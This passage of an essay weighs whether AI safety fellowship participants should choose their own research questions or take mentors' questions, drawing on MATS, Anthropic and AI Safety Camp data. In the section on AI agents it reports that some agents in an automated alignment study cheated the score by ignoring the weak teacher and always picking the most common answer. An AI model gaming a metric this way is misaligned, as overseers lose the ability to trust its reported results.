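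A matching algorithm can't fix this, because it only determines who misses out. The number of places matters more. If Reyes could supervise three fellows instead of two, Ana would get Monitor, their second choice, under the same method. But programs don't necessarily give more places to the mentors fellows like best. *MATS mentor selection* explains that, for an earlier cohort of about 80, MATS set each mentor's number of fellows mainly from its advisors' ratings and recommendations. For returning mentors, it also used ratings from research managers and past fellows. MATS still relies on judgement for this. The job advertised in its *(Senior) Program Manager, Mentor Selection* (2026) includes proposing how to divide fellows among mentors and research agendas.

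That may well be sensible, since applicants might favor famous names or fashionable topics. But it gives MATS's advisors a large say in which questions fellows can work on, months before anybody pitches a project.

Fellows also have to rank projects with little information. A fellow who hears 30 pitches and has a 40-hour week to investigate them can spend 80 minutes on each. More likely, the fellow will pick two or three that sounded good and spend a couple of days on each, and may overlook an excellent project pitched by a dull speaker. In the worked example, Ana's ranking of Hints above Monitor could be based on only a ten-minute talk, and the algorithm would give it the same weight as a ranking based on a month's work.

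The problem starts at the application stage. Google DeepMind gives applicants to its stream 22 illustrative project directions, but warns that the real projects will be similar rather than identical. Applicants therefore choose the stream partly for projects it may not offer. Letting them read about the final projects and ask questions before ranking them should help, and takes far less time than Nanda's five weeks, but it can't show them what it's like to be three weeks into a project.

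Some fellows will end up in a stream they ranked low, however good the information is. MATS's *B2 — Stream–applicant matching* looked at the 108 people who accepted offers for summer 2026. Forty (37%) joined their first-choice stream, and 66 (61%) joined one of their top three. Another 24 (27% of the 90 who joined a stream on their list) got their fourth choice or lower. The remaining 18 joined a stream that wasn't on their list, often because they hadn't submitted a list.

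MATS reads these figures as a sign that the preference lists work, and they partly support that. But they leave out anyone who turned down an offer, and people are probably more likely to turn down a stream they ranked low. They also describe streams rather than projects, so a fellow who gets their first-choice stream can still end up with their third-choice project after its pitch session.

How bad a third-choice match is depends on how much the fellow can change the project afterwards. In a stream where the mentors fix the direction, Ana would spend 12 weeks on their last choice, a benchmark. If Lund is willing to rework the project, Ana could add tasks that test individual reasoning steps, and within a few weeks the work might be closer to Ana's own question than Hints would have been.

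## Do mentors' questions start faster and come better scoped?

Ana may not want to build Lund's benchmark, but could probably start on it in the first week. Lund has presumably checked whether somebody has already built one like it, knows roughly how much computing it needs, and has an idea of what result would be worth writing up. Ana would have to find all of this out before starting to work on deleting reasoning steps instead. No program is known to have measured how much time a mentor's question saves, so the argument that it saves time relies on reports from fellows and mentors and some arithmetic.

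Nanda argues in *Neel Nanda MATS applications open due Aug 29* that using research taste takes very little time, so supervisors can use theirs to guide newcomers. Nanda meets each pair of fellows for an hour and a half a week, enough time to steer them away from a dead end, suggest a cleaner experiment or mention a paper they have missed. Mentors also have more reason to stay engaged with a question they care about. Nanda, for instance, says that applications matching Nanda's own interests are more exciting.

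Newcomers' ideas are often weak. *How to succeed as an early stage researcher*, which draws mostly on experience in AI governance, estimates that 80–100% of early-career project ideas are bad. That is one person's guess, but a fellow quoted in Rocket, Gil and colleagues' (2023) review of MATS's summer 2023 program also expected to have worked on "far less promising stuff" without their mentor's research taste.

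At Anthropic, researchers can do much of the scoping before a fellow arrives. Baig, Joren and Benton collected 93 proposals that full-time researchers had pitched to Anthropic's fellows for *TASTE*, a paper on whether AI models can judge safety research proposals. Each proposal ran to about 700 words and described a four-month project for one or two people, with up to $15,000 a month for computing. For the January 2026 cohort, 74 proposals competed in the first round of selection before any fellow heard a pitch, whereas an idea that a fellow has in week one hasn't yet been compared with others in this way.

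### Counting the weeks

A simple formula makes the cost of choosing a question explicit:

expected working weeks = T − s − p·r

T is the length of the program in weeks, s is the weeks spent on scoping, p is the probability that the first question fails, and r is the weeks lost if it does. The values in the table are invented.

| Question | T | s | p | r | Expected working weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
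| Assigned, 12-week program | 12 | 1 | 0.2 | 4 | 10.2 |
| Fellow's own, 12-week program | 12 | 4 | 0.4 | 4 | 6.4 |
| Assigned, 24-week program | 24 | 1 | 0.2 | 4 | 22.2 |
| Fellow's own, 24-week program | 24 | 4 | 0.4 | 4 | 18.4 |

In both programs, fellows with their own question start work 3.8 weeks later than fellows with an assigned one, but the delay matters much more in the shorter program. They get 63% as many working weeks as fellows with an assigned question in a 12-week program, and 83% as many in a 24-week program.

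Longer scoping accounts for 3.0 weeks of the 3.8-week gap, and the higher risk of failure for the other 0.8. Even an assigned question that was certain to fail would leave seven weeks of the 12-week program, more than the 6.4 left by the fellow's own question. The result therefore depends almost entirely on the assumption that fellows need four weeks to scope a question. GovAI gives them two. With s = 2, the fellow's own question leaves 8.4 weeks, and the assigned question leaves more only if its chance of failure is below 65%.

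The right value of T isn't obvious either. MATS reports that about 75% of its fellows continue into the extension. With six extra months, T is about 38 weeks, and a fellow's own question leaves roughly 90% as many working weeks as an assigned one. However, MATS decides on extensions partly by reviewing what fellows produce in the first 12 weeks, so a fellow who starts slowly could miss the extra months that would have made up for it. According to the *MATS Spring 2024 extension retrospective*, fellows generally felt they had only just started to build momentum during a ten-week program.

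The formula also treats all working weeks as equal, though six weeks on an excellent question may well be worth more than ten on a dull one. It can't be used to estimate how often a fellow's own question is the excellent one.

### How long fellows take to settle on a question

Four weeks is somewhat high compared with what fellows describe. *My reflections on doing a research fellowship*, by a lawyer who took part in Pivotal's nine-week program, describes spending weeks one to three on writing outlines and narrowing the question. The lawyer had already chosen a broad topic, the liability of AI companies under UK law, and had discussed it with a research manager in the weeks before the program. Three or four promising mentors were unavailable, and a suitable one agreed only shortly before the program started.

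This fellow still finished a paper in the nine weeks, but most of the others finished theirs after the program ended. Besides scoping the question, the fellow spent the first three weeks moving to London, meeting the cohort and going to a lot of talks, and would have done those things with an assigned question too.

A MATS team had more trouble choosing a project. *How (not) to choose a research project*, by Garrett, Chu and Johannes, describes how the three fellows went through three rounds of project selection in three weeks. They first wanted to find a general method for turning intuitive concepts, such as roundness, into precise definitions, but dropped the idea after some reading and a conversation with another researcher. Their second idea was to improve information theory. They dropped it when Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, asked for a concrete example of how this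 would help and they didn't have one. Their third was to examine how a particular kind of training changes a language model's weights, in the hope of learning what makes a model pursue goals. A commenter soon objected that this was probably too hard to tackle directly.

Their mentor, John Wentworth, had called the first idea the best he had heard yet. The team later learned that it was among the first he had looked at in their cohort, and that the others were even worse. A mentor who lets fellows propose questions therefore has to say clearly how good an idea is, as well as how it compares with other proposals. Still, Garrett and colleagues thought each round had deepened their understanding of the field, so the three weeks were arguably not all wasted.

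In MATS's summer 2023 program, about a quarter of fellows told Rocket and colleagues that they had total creative control over their research direction. Another quarter had picked from a list or received an assigned project, and the rest were somewhere in between. All of them had to submit a research plan halfway through a research phase of about eight weeks. The plans scored 74 out of 100 on average. Fellows lost the most points when they had to explain which risk their work addressed and how it would help, and did better at laying out the research itself. (Some neglected the exercise, in a few cases because their mentors told them to get on with their research.)

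These fellows seem to have been better at planning a project than at justifying it. If newcomers typically find justification hardest, a mentor's question helps them most with that, provided the mentor explains why the question matters.

Experienced researchers have also been slow to choose a question. Ethan Perez, who mentors fellows from Anthropic, recalls in *How I select alignment research projects* once spending a month reading and thinking about what to work on. Autonomy also seems to set PhD students back in the short term, and they have years to recover, whereas fellows have weeks.

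### Spending time to save time

Uri Alon, a biologist at the Weizmann Institute, makes the best-known case for choosing problems slowly in *How To Choose a Good Scientific Problem* (2009). He compares problems by feasibility, measured for example by how long the project should take, and by interest, meaning how much the project would add to knowledge. A researcher can cross out any problem that another one beats on both. The remaining problems form a Pareto front, where a more interesting problem is always harder.

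The right balance between feasibility and interest depends on the person. Alon recommends an easy problem for a beginning graduate student, because early success builds confidence, and a problem that is both feasible and interesting for a postdoc, whose time is limited. Neither case quite fits fellows, since many are as new to research as the student and have even less time than the postdoc. They are also likely to misjudge feasibility. Alon warns that problems that look easy on paper are often hard in practice, and that those that look hard are nearly impossible.

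New members of Alon's lab are not allowed to commit to a problem for their first three months. They spend that time reading, talking and planning. Alon thinks each week spent choosing a problem can save months or even years later. Fellows in a 12-week program who followed the same rule could not commit to a problem until about the end of the program.

The formula helps explain why the rule suits a lab better than a fellowship. Another week of scoping is worthwhile only if it reduces p·r by more than a week. If a fellow would lose four weeks to a failed question, the extra week has to lower the chance of failure by more than 25 percentage points, which a week of reading is unlikely to do. If a PhD student would lose a year, a reduction of two points is enough. A mentor's question can give a fellow some of the benefit of a slow choice without the wait, because the mentor did the reading and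 ran the failed experiments years ago.

Scoping reduces the chance that a project fails, and testing its riskiest part early reduces r, the time lost when it does fail. Steinhardt (2018) argues in *Research as a stochastic decision process* that researchers should start with whatever tells them the most per unit of time, rather than work from the easiest part of a project to the hardest.

Suppose a fellow plans to run the hint test from earlier on three models. Building the full set of questions and the code takes 15 working days and has a 90% chance of working. The project also depends on the hints changing the models' answers often enough to study. The fellow can check that in two days with 20 handwritten questions, and gives it a 60% chance. (These numbers are invented too.)

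- If the fellow starts with the check, there is a 40% chance of discovering a fatal problem and saving 15 days of building. The expected saving is six days.
- If the fellow starts with the building, there is a 10% chance of saving the two-day check. The expected saving is a fifth of a day.

With more than two parts, it's easier to give each one a failure rate, −ln(q)/t, where q is its chance of success and t is the time it takes. This assumes that a problem is equally likely to come to light at any point during the work. The check has a much higher rate (about 0.26 a day) than the building (about 0.007), so the fellow should do the check first.

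A newcomer can apply the rule but has to guess the probabilities. A mentor who has run hint tests may know that one of the three models hardly ever changes its answer, and can say so in a minute. The mentor can give this kind of help even when the fellow came up with the question. If the invented figures are even roughly right, much of the time a mentor saves comes from scoping, and fellows could save a good part of that time on their own questions.

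Perez similarly often runs about a day of experiments, writes up the results and motivation in a short document, and asks colleagues for comments before deciding whether to continue. He warns that simply following interesting results will probably work less well for junior researchers unless a mentor gives them a good direction or checks the one they have.

### Untested, stale and oversized questions

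A question can come from a mentor and still be bad, and experienced researchers often disagree about which proposals are good. Baig and colleagues asked ten researchers with between six months and four years of experience in AI safety to score research proposals written by an AI model. When the researchers worked alone, they agreed with their colleagues on which of two proposals was better 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Agreement rose to 68% for judgements they were strongly confident in after discussing them with a partner.

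The ten researchers sometimes scored proposals outside their own specialism, so a mentor choosing within a familiar agenda should do better. But the reasons for the researchers' disagreements suggest that the improvement would be limited. An AI model sorted 129 of the disagreements by their main cause. Only 9% arose because someone didn't know about earlier work, which a well-read mentor would catch. Other disagreements could persist indefinitely even between two good mentors. In 23% of cases, the researchers had different expectations about matters such as how well a technique would generalise, and in 21% they weighted importance, novelty and tractability differently.

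**Questions can also become outdated.** Nanda's research interests have changed a fair bit, and he is now fairly pessimistic about completely reverse-engineering AI models. A fellow who found an old project list could start work on a question that the mentor who proposed it no longer finds promising. Other people may also answer the question first. *My AI safety independent research engineer path so far* warns that work can become outdated within weeks because a group at a large AI company has run similar experiments. SPAR's long gap between proposal and first day leaves time for that to happen.

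**The first step of an assigned project may be untested.** *Project swap*, a biologist's account from the American Society for Biochemistry and Molecular Biology, describes an assigned doctoral project that went badly. The student had skipped the usual trial periods in several labs, and early in the second year was given a project studying variants of a human gene in yeast. There was very little earlier research, which the student saw as a chance to be a pioneer. The team planned to study ten variants but never got past the first two, because each repetition of the experiment gave a different result.

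In the formula, that student had a low s and a very high r. Two weeks of testing whether the yeast gave consistent results might have exposed the problem before anyone listed ten variants. A fellow with an assigned question should probably ask on the first day what the mentor has already tried. If the mentor has tried nothing, the fellow should treat the mentor's estimate of a 20% chance of failure as only a hope.

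**Mentors need time to prepare questions.** The formula leaves this time out because the mentor does the work, usually before the program starts. Rocket and colleagues estimated that mentors often had only one or two hours a week for technical conversations with fellows, which comes to 12 to 24 hours over 12 weeks. If a mentor spends one eight-hour day writing and testing a proposal, the preparation takes at least a third as long as all the supervision that follows. This is worthwhile if a fellow takes the project, but the mentor gets little for the day's work if the proposal attracts nobody or loses out to 73 others.

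A team may also abandon the carefully prepared plan, as some AI Safety Camp teams did with their mentors' plans.

### What changes when AI agents can run the first experiments

AI agents that write code and run experiments have made ideas much easier to test. In the study behind Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), part of its fellows program, two human researchers spent seven days on weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weak AI model teaches a stronger one. The aim is for the stronger model to perform as well as it could have with a perfect teacher, which would score 1. Performing no better than the weak teacher would score 0. The humans reached 0.23.

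Nine copies of the model Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for five more days. They proposed ideas, ran experiments and shared their findings. They reached 0.97. This took 800 hours of the agents' time in total and cost about $18,000, or $22 an hour.

A fellow with a few hundred dollars could therefore try several ideas in the time it once took to set up one. Suppose agents cut the time needed to scope a fellow's own question from four weeks to two, and the time lost to a failure from four weeks to one for everyone. In a 12-week program, a fellow's own question would then leave 9.6 weeks and an assigned one 10.8. The gap would shrink from 3.8 weeks to 1.2, removing much of the speed argument for assigned questions.

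Not every field will see savings on this scale. *I underestimated safety research speedups from safe AI* describes a project that became much harder to speed up once it moved from toy models to real ones. Each run took more than three hours instead of less than one, and the results were harder to interpret. The paper estimates that 6 to 12 months of progress in tools might make such work 1.5 to 2 times as fast. A policy fellow waiting for an expert to comment on a draft will gain even less.

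The agents answered the question very quickly, but people had already scoped it for them. Anthropic also chose a problem that suited the agents unusually well, because a single score measured success. Some agents found ways to cheat the score, such as ignoring the weak teacher and always choosing the most common answer. When the researchers tried the agents' best method at production scale, it didn't produce a statistically significant improvement.

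Small differences in the agents' instructions had large effects. When every agent started from the same point, they soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress. Giving each a different starting point, even a vague one, helped a lot, but prescribing each step of the workflow seriously hurt their performance. Nine copies of a language model are weak evidence about human fellows, but a mentor who also directs agents may find that agents do better with a one-line question than with a page of instructions.

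When ideas are easy to try, knowing which ideas and results to believe becomes more valuable. Africa (2026), in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, argues that the main obstacle in alignment research is turning vague worries into precise questions and deciding which directions matter. AI can suggest 20 ways to make a concern precise, but in Africa's view it couldn't yet reliably identify which one captured the concern, and probably wouldn't for at least another 18 months. Choosing good directions would therefore matter more as the research became easier to carry out. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) predicts a similar problem across science, with AI generating a large number of ideas that somebody has to validate.

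Anthropic's researchers suggest a way around this, at least for problems with a clear score. Agents that can run enough cheap experiments may not need much research taste, because they can find by trial and error what a researcher with better taste would have chosen. The hard part is then making sure the experiments are sound.

Researchers have begun to measure how well AI models judge proposals. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses 1,099 machine-learning proposals to test whether models can spot an unsound idea before anyone spends time and computing on it. In safety research, Baig and colleagues found in August 2026 that the best model they tested, Fable 5, agreed with experienced researchers on 60% of 92 pairs of proposals. They estimated that human experts would agree on 77%. Most of the other models did no better than chance. But Fable 5 agreed on 69% of the pairs written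 in response to different prompts, and the researchers expect future models could close the gap.

AI models are already decent at writing proposals. Baig and colleagues generated 40 with a model and entered the best two in the selection round for Anthropic's January 2026 cohort without disclosing their source. One came last and the other came 37th out of 74, and nobody noticed that a model had written either of them. A fellow can now arrive on the first day with many plausible proposals, and a mentor can no longer take a well-written one as a sign that the fellow has thought hard about the question.

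Quick experiments may also make it easier to give up on a question. *How LLMs could be used to make research better, rather than worse* points out that researchers who have spent a year on a project understandably want to publish whatever they have. Someone who has spent three days on it can more easily drop it. This removes one of the better reasons for fellows to choose an assigned question as the safer option.

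Mentors, however, have no more time than before. A fellow who used to bring one experiment to the weekly meeting may now bring five, and a mentor with an hour for the meeting has 12 minutes to decide whether each is worth pursuing.

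## Does choosing a question train research taste and independence?

A fellow who brings five experiments to a weekly meeting gets the mentor's opinion on each and can compare it with their own. Nanda thinks people learn research taste largely from comparisons like these. *My Research Process* (2025) compares a newcomer's intuition to an untrained neural network, which guesses badly until it has been trained on many examples. The newcomer makes a judgement, learns whether it was right, and adjusts. Talent helps, but Nanda doesn't expect anyone to start with good taste.

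Fellows get feedback on some judgements much sooner than on others. A fellow running the hint test can reword a hint in the morning and know by the afternoon whether the models respond to it. Nanda says feedback on small decisions like this, such as how to design an experiment or read a graph, often takes minutes to days. Over 12 weeks, a fellow may get a hundred rounds of practice at these decisions, but perhaps only one at choosing a question.

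The feedback is also hard to interpret. According to *A Model of Research Skill*, which draws on interviews with people who have done good research, feedback seems to be worse in research than in programming or startups. A disappointing project could mean that the fellow chose a bad question, handled a good one badly, or was unlucky. Nanda suggests keeping a research log and asking which of the three was the cause.

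### One project is a small sample

A fellow presents results in the last week of a program, but it may take another year to learn whether anyone finds them useful. By then the fellow has moved on and the mentor is supervising other people, so they may never review the choice of question together.

A fellow can learn only a little about their own judgement from one project, as some invented numbers show. Suppose people with good judgement pick questions that work out 60% of the time, and people with poor judgement pick questions that work out 40% of the time. If a fellow starts with a 50% probability that their judgement is good, one successful project raises it to 60%. If they did 20 projects and 12 succeeded, it would rise to about 84%, but 20 projects of 12 weeks each would take more than four and a half years.

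A mentor's opinion of a question is weaker evidence of a fellow's judgement than a finished project, but it is much faster to get. Suppose the mentor correctly predicts whether a question will work out 70% of the time. If a successful project multiplies the odds that the fellow has good judgement by 1.5, a mentor's approval multiplies them by about 1.17. Approvals and rejections partly cancel out, so about six opinions, which a mentor could give in an hour, provide as much information as one project.

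Mentors may be less accurate than that. If the researchers in Baig and colleagues' study, who agreed 53% of the time, were equally accurate and made their mistakes independently, each was right about 62% of the time. At that accuracy, it would take about 17 opinions to match one project, but gathering them would still take much less time than 12 weeks of work.

These figures treat a project as a single success or failure, but Nanda points out that people can learn much more from a project than whether it succeeded. A fellow who writes down their predictions in advance may find that they were right about the method, wrong about how long it would take, and far too optimistic about how surprising the result would be, though all of these lessons come from one question.

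### Getting more rounds into 12 weeks

Olah designed many of the exercises in *Research Taste Exercises* to get around this shortage. Their feedback is worse than a real project's, but Olah expects people to get orders of magnitude more of it. The table compares some of Olah's and Nanda's suggestions with two ways of arranging the projects. It assumes a fellow predicts three of the mentor's answers each week, and rates a list of ten ideas twice.

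| Method | Judgements in 12 weeks | Where the verdict comes from |
|---|---|---|
| One full project of the fellow's choice | 1 | The result, and later the people who use it |
| Two-week sprints | Up to 6 | The result of each sprint |
| Predicting the mentor's answers | 36 | The mentor, within minutes |
| Rating a list of ideas | 20 | The mentor, and later anyone who tries the ideas |
| An assigned project, then a chosen one | 1 | The result of the second project |

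**Rating a list.** In Olah's version, the newcomer writes down research ideas and a mentor rates each from one to ten. After some reflection, the two discuss the ideas they still disagree about. The exercise probably works better if the fellow rates the ideas first. Suppose Ana gives the idea of deleting reasoning steps a nine and Lund gives it a four. Lund explains that a model can often fill in a missing step, so many of the deletions would change nothing. Ana can now check the other nine ideas for the same problem. If Ana rates the list again in week ten without looking at the old scores, Ana can then compare the two sets to see which opinions have changed.

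The list remains useful after the program. Olah recommends that researchers notice when other people try ideas they have had, and compare the results with their own expectations. Seeing somebody else publish the idea can be uncomfortable, but that person has done months of work to test it.

Nanda suggests that before asking a mentor whether to run experiment A or B, a fellow should predict both the mentor's answer and the reasons for it. If the prediction is wrong, the fellow should find out what the mentor knew or noticed that the fellow didn't. Nanda also strongly recommends restating the mentor's argument in one's own words and asking what is missing. These exercises take a few minutes of a meeting that would happen anyway, and they work just as well when the mentor supplied the question.

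Papers can partly replace a mentor. A fellow can read how an experiment worked, then predict its results and limitations before reading on. Nanda warns that selective publication makes papers a biased sample, and that even great papers contain flaws.

A fellow who learns to predict Lund's opinions perfectly will also have learned Lund's mistakes. As a partial remedy, Olah's exercises include asking where one's own research community has gone wrong over the last few years and making the strongest case for a neighbouring group with different taste. A program could also ask Reyes to rate the same list as Lund. If they disagree as often as the researchers in Baig and colleagues' study, Ana will quickly learn that she can't treat either set of ratings as the correct answers.

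A short sprint lets a fellow choose a question and see the results. Nanda's ideal application is a small version of this: the applicant finds a hypothesis about a model's internals, gathers evidence for and against it, and writes it up. Nanda's exploration phase ends with a longer sprint.

Six sprints in a row would use up a whole fellowship and probably leave the fellow without a finished paper. The fellow would also tend to choose questions that produce something within two weeks. In a reply that Olah published with the exercises, the computer scientist Boaz Barak recommends looking for problems that capture the main obstacle in an area, even if the result won't sound impressive. A fellow who learned to choose questions only from sprints would have little reason to pick such a problem.

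A fellow could spend six weeks on an assigned question and then choose the next one. By week seven, the fellow in the earlier example has working code, knows which models respond to hints, and has an odd result to follow up. The fellow still makes only one real choice, but it is much better informed than it would have been in week one. However, six weeks is rather short for either project. If the fellow needs a publication to get a job, the mentor may reasonably advise finishing the first project instead of starting a second.

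### Practice at choosing, or a good question first?

Some researchers think newcomers should choose their own questions from the start. Sergey Gorbunov, another computer scientist who replied to Olah, advised graduate students not to listen to established researchers, who have their own agendas. Gorbunov argued that graduate school is the only place where people can fail as many times as they need to, and joked that students could use this advice to reject it. The AI researcher Christian Szegedy recalled that most of Szegedy's research mistakes came from listening to respected mentors' criticisms, and that most of the good work began with ideas that everybody initially called useless or uninteresting.

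Olah saw a lot of truth in Szegedy's view but warned about survivorship bias, because people whose useless-sounding ideas really were useless are less likely to be giving career advice. Olah suspected that many PhD students would find it very hard to set their own agenda from the start, and that others would thrive.

A stronger argument for choosing comes from Olah's conversations with PhD students. Some of them try to adapt their interests to what an advisor will accept, and Olah thinks this produces ideas "optimized for compromise rather than quality" and deprives them of a chance to build taste. This can happen even when the people around them officially support whatever they want to do. A fellow who is free to choose a question but has an unenthusiastic mentor could have the same problem.

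There is also a good case for starting with someone else's question. Nanda says that trying to force good judgement early can be counterproductive, and that it is normal for new researchers to rely heavily on mentors or established research directions. Meanwhile, they can work on skills with faster feedback, such as coding, running experiments and explaining simple results.

Olah similarly describes people who try to find the perfect problem before they have done any research. Olah suggests that they help with somebody else's project, which teaches them what the work is like without a long commitment and should be less stressful than leading a project. For students whose interests differ from their advisor's, Olah suggests either moving to a better environment or temporarily adopting the group's interests and exercising good taste within them. The second option is close to what a fellow does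 with a mentor-assigned question.

Nanda's experience as a mentor gives some support to both sides. Newcomers often arrive far too attached to flawed ideas and respond badly to criticism, and Nanda finds that seeing some of those ideas fail helps a lot. Working on a mentor's question won't easily teach this, because a fellow whose mentor's idea fails learns something about the idea but not that their own confidence was misplaced. Fellows don't need 12 weeks to learn this, though, since an exciting idea can fail in three days.

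Much of the disagreement depends on whether practice at small research decisions makes people better at choosing questions. Nanda defines taste broadly, to include spotting which odd results deserve attention, designing experiments that separate two explanations, and finding the main point in a messy set of findings. Nanda also thinks good judgement is a fairly general skill, so getting better at one part of taste often helps with the rest. If so, the decisions fellows make while working on an assigned question can also improve their ability to choose one.

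Olah's definition is narrower. In *Chris Olah on working at top AI labs without an undergrad*, he says taste also includes picking good ways to attack a problem, but he separates it from technique, which is skill in carrying out the work. He thinks taste is probably the harder of the two to develop. On this view, a fellow could spend three months becoming excellent at training models without getting much better at choosing what to train them for.

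Transfer is probably partial. Nanda tells newcomers to expect their judgement about whole projects to develop more slowly than their judgement about experiments, which suggests that practice at one doesn't fully train the other. A fellow who has run the hint test will be better at telling which related questions are feasible, but not necessarily which ones matter. No fellowship is known to have followed its participants for long enough to settle this, so the closest evidence comes from the later careers of PhD students.

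### Practice at justifying a question

Fellows can practise explaining why a question matters even if they didn't choose it. MATS's *Machine Learning Alignment & Theory Scholars* describes a short research plan that fellows write about a month into the program. The plan has three parts:

- The threat model explains what could go wrong with advanced AI. For the hint test, it might be that a company relies on reading a model's reasoning to catch dangerous plans, and the model leaves those plans out.
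- The theory of change might be that a company would add other safeguards if it knew how often its models' reasoning omits something important.
- The deliverables are what the fellow will produce, such as a set of test questions, code and a paper.

A fellow who proposed the hint test has to work out the first two parts, alone or with advice, while one who received it from a mentor could copy them from the project description. Copying would still produce a good plan, but the fellow would get little practice. They would learn more by drafting both parts before hearing the mentor's version and then comparing the two.

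In winter 2023–24, MATS required every fellow to submit a research plan halfway through a ten-week research phase, and ten alumni graded the plans. The median total score was 76 out of 100. The median scores were 15 out of 20 for the threat model and 32 out of 40 for both the theory of change and the planned work, so fellows did slightly worse on the threat model. MATS concluded that most fellows could put together and present a research plan effectively.

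MATS's grades for research plans don't measure whether a fellow is good at choosing questions. A fellow who borrowed a question could get the same score as one who came up with their own. MATS graded each plan only once, so the scores can't show whether fellows improved. The graders also assessed only one project from each fellow, so the scores don't show whether the fellow picked a better question than the alternatives. And they graded the plans before the results came in, so an elegant plan could have scored very well even if the experiment later failed.

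Plan scores from later cohorts have been poor predictors of how fellows do. MATS's *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?*, an unsigned 2026 analysis that appears to be internal to the program, compared plan scores with mentors' ratings in three cohorts. The rank correlations were 0.23, 0.11 and 0.06, where 1 means the two measures put people in the same order and 0 means the orders are unrelated. Correlations between plan scores and fellows' later publications ranged from −0.04 to 0.08.

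The low figures could be partly noise, since each cohort had at most about 100 fellows with scores. The graders may also have valued something that mentors didn't, such as a project's potential to reduce risk. Neither mentors' ratings nor publication counts measure taste directly, so the plans could still teach it. The analysis recommends keeping the plan, because it makes fellows think their project through, but not substituting its grade for mentors' ratings.

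MATS's plan would train taste better if fellows also wrote down what they expect to find. In another reply to Olah, Preetum Nakkiran recommends doing this in a few pages before committing more than a month to a project. Like MATS's plan, these pages also cover why the question is interesting and why the answer would be valuable. Fellows could then check their judgement against the result in week 12. They could also name the best question they rejected and explain why, so that they compare at least two.

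### Independence in stages

MATS gives fellows more independence over time. In MATS's *Autumn 2026*, fellows develop their research directions together with mentors, "with increasing independence throughout the program". In the winter 2023–24 cohort, fellows who continued into the extension still had their mentors' support, but less often, and MATS intended their autonomy to grow gradually. MATS (2025) and MATS (2026) both expected fellows to have high autonomy by the extension, which MATS (2026) estimated makes up about 60% of fellows' total time in MATS.

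To stay on, fellows have to persuade other people that their work deserves to continue. In winter 2023–24, MATS considered the mentor's endorsement, the grade on the fellow's research plan, and whether the fellow had secured independent funding. Of the 42 fellows who applied to the Long-Term Future Fund, a grantmaker, 30 received money. For the summer 2025 cohort, reviewers who didn't know who had written each plan helped decide which fellows could stay. This is useful practice at defending a project to strangers, though it may also encourage fellows to write the plan that a reviewer wants to read.

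But independence in carrying out a project is different from independence in choosing one. Fellows generally use the extension to continue research they have already started, and MATS expected the winter 2023–24 fellows to turn that research into publications. A fellow with high autonomy decides which experiment to run next, notices when something has gone wrong, and finishes the paper without much help. A fellow could do all of this with a question a mentor assigned in the first week, working with growing independence for 15 months without ever choosing a question.

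Mentors also vary in how much of each kind of independence they allow. In one biosecurity stream for autumn 2026, the fellow may propose projects that the mentor hasn't thought of, and can try several in the first week before picking one. The mentor has to agree that the project is useful and viable, and offers strategic advice but won't debug code, so the fellow needs both kinds of independence almost immediately. *Picking Mentors For Research Programmes*, by a former MATS fellow, describes mentors at the other extreme, who mostly want research engineers to implement experiments for them.

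Two fellows from winter 2023–24 described what can go wrong in each case. One had a mentor who only wanted them to code, not ask questions or think about the bigger picture, and didn't realise this soon enough. The other had a mentor who knew little more than what the project was. This fellow enjoyed the intellectual freedom but would have liked the mentor to be more involved, and got help from another fellow and a research manager instead. Without that help, the fellow could have made many choices with very little feedback on whether they were good.

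Fellows report that their research taste improves. In the same cohort, they rated their ability to "independently iterate on research direction" at the beginning and end of the program. A five meant that a fellow could tell when they were stuck but not necessarily find a better direction, and an eight meant that they could typically find and pursue good directions alone. The average rating rose by 1.35 points, compared with 1.53 for technical skill and 1.93 for knowledge of the field.

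This is weak evidence that choosing a question trains taste. Fellows rated themselves, there was no comparison group, and the average combines people who chose their question with people who didn't. The rating also covers redesigning proposals and abandoning unproductive directions, which fellows can practise on a mentor's question. Selection makes the effect of training even harder to measure. For winter 2027, MATS tests applicants to its empirical track on research taste and technical skill before they can apply to a stream, so some of the taste its fellows have at the end will predate the program.

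The ability to choose questions becomes essential at the next stage, the residency. MATS's *A home for long-horizon AI safety research that reduces catastrophic risk* describes residency advisors as "a resource, not a line of oversight". Residents typically have a progress review every 12 weeks and decide between reviews when to ask for feedback. MATS also concluded from 23 interviews with hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 that AI automation was raising expectations of what people contribute.

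A fellow can therefore leave the extension with a good paper and a strong reference but no experience of choosing a research question. The extension is probably the best time to get that experience, because it is long enough for a second project and the fellow still has a mentor to point out bad ideas.

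## What happened when programs let participants choose freely?

AI Safety Camp has let newcomers choose research questions since its first edition in 2018, at first mostly without a mentor to point out bad ones. It is a nonprofit program in which teams spend a few months on a safety project, usually part-time and online. Its organisers have run 11 editions and changed their minds several times about who should supply the questions. This makes its history the closest thing the field has to a comparison of the two approaches, though a weak one, because almost everything else about the camp changed too. Refine, a much smaller program that ran once in 2022, asked fellows to come up with entire research agendas of their own.

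### Five teams in Gran Canaria

*The first AI Safety Camp & onwards*, by two of the camp's organisers (Ellen and Linsefors, 2018), reports that the camp received 32 applications and accepted 25 people, four of whom couldn't come. Fellows wrote down the topics they wanted to work on, and the organisers held a series of calls to form five teams around the most popular ones. The teams prepared online for about six weeks, then worked together for ten days in a hostel in Gran Canaria.

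The camp cost €11,572, or about €550 per fellow, and produced some results within weeks. A team working on bounded rationality (roughly, how to reason well with limited time and computing power) got money from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano to continue. Another wrote a blog post and some code for an existing set of safety tests. At least two fellows changed their career plans towards AI safety, and eight more reported feeling more motivated or more confident about research.

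A third team began a paper on AI agents in environments that can respond to how an agent makes decisions, as well as to what it does. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* earned a spotlight presentation at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2021. The choice of question turned out well, but this recognition came more than three years after the fellows started.

One team of five split into two groups because one of its topics seemed too small for five people. The organisers recommended a limit of four per team in future. A smaller limit helps, but the organisers had also formed teams around popular topics before anyone had scoped them, and a popular topic may not have enough work for everyone who chooses it.

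Finding advisers was harder. Many senior researchers were slow to answer emails, so organisers who waited until the teams had topics risked getting replies too late. Writing earlier would have meant contacting many people who didn't specialise in the topics the teams eventually chose. The organisers had no time to work out a strategy, and teams ended up contacting whatever advisers the organisers could find. SPAR avoids this problem because every question on its list already has a mentor.

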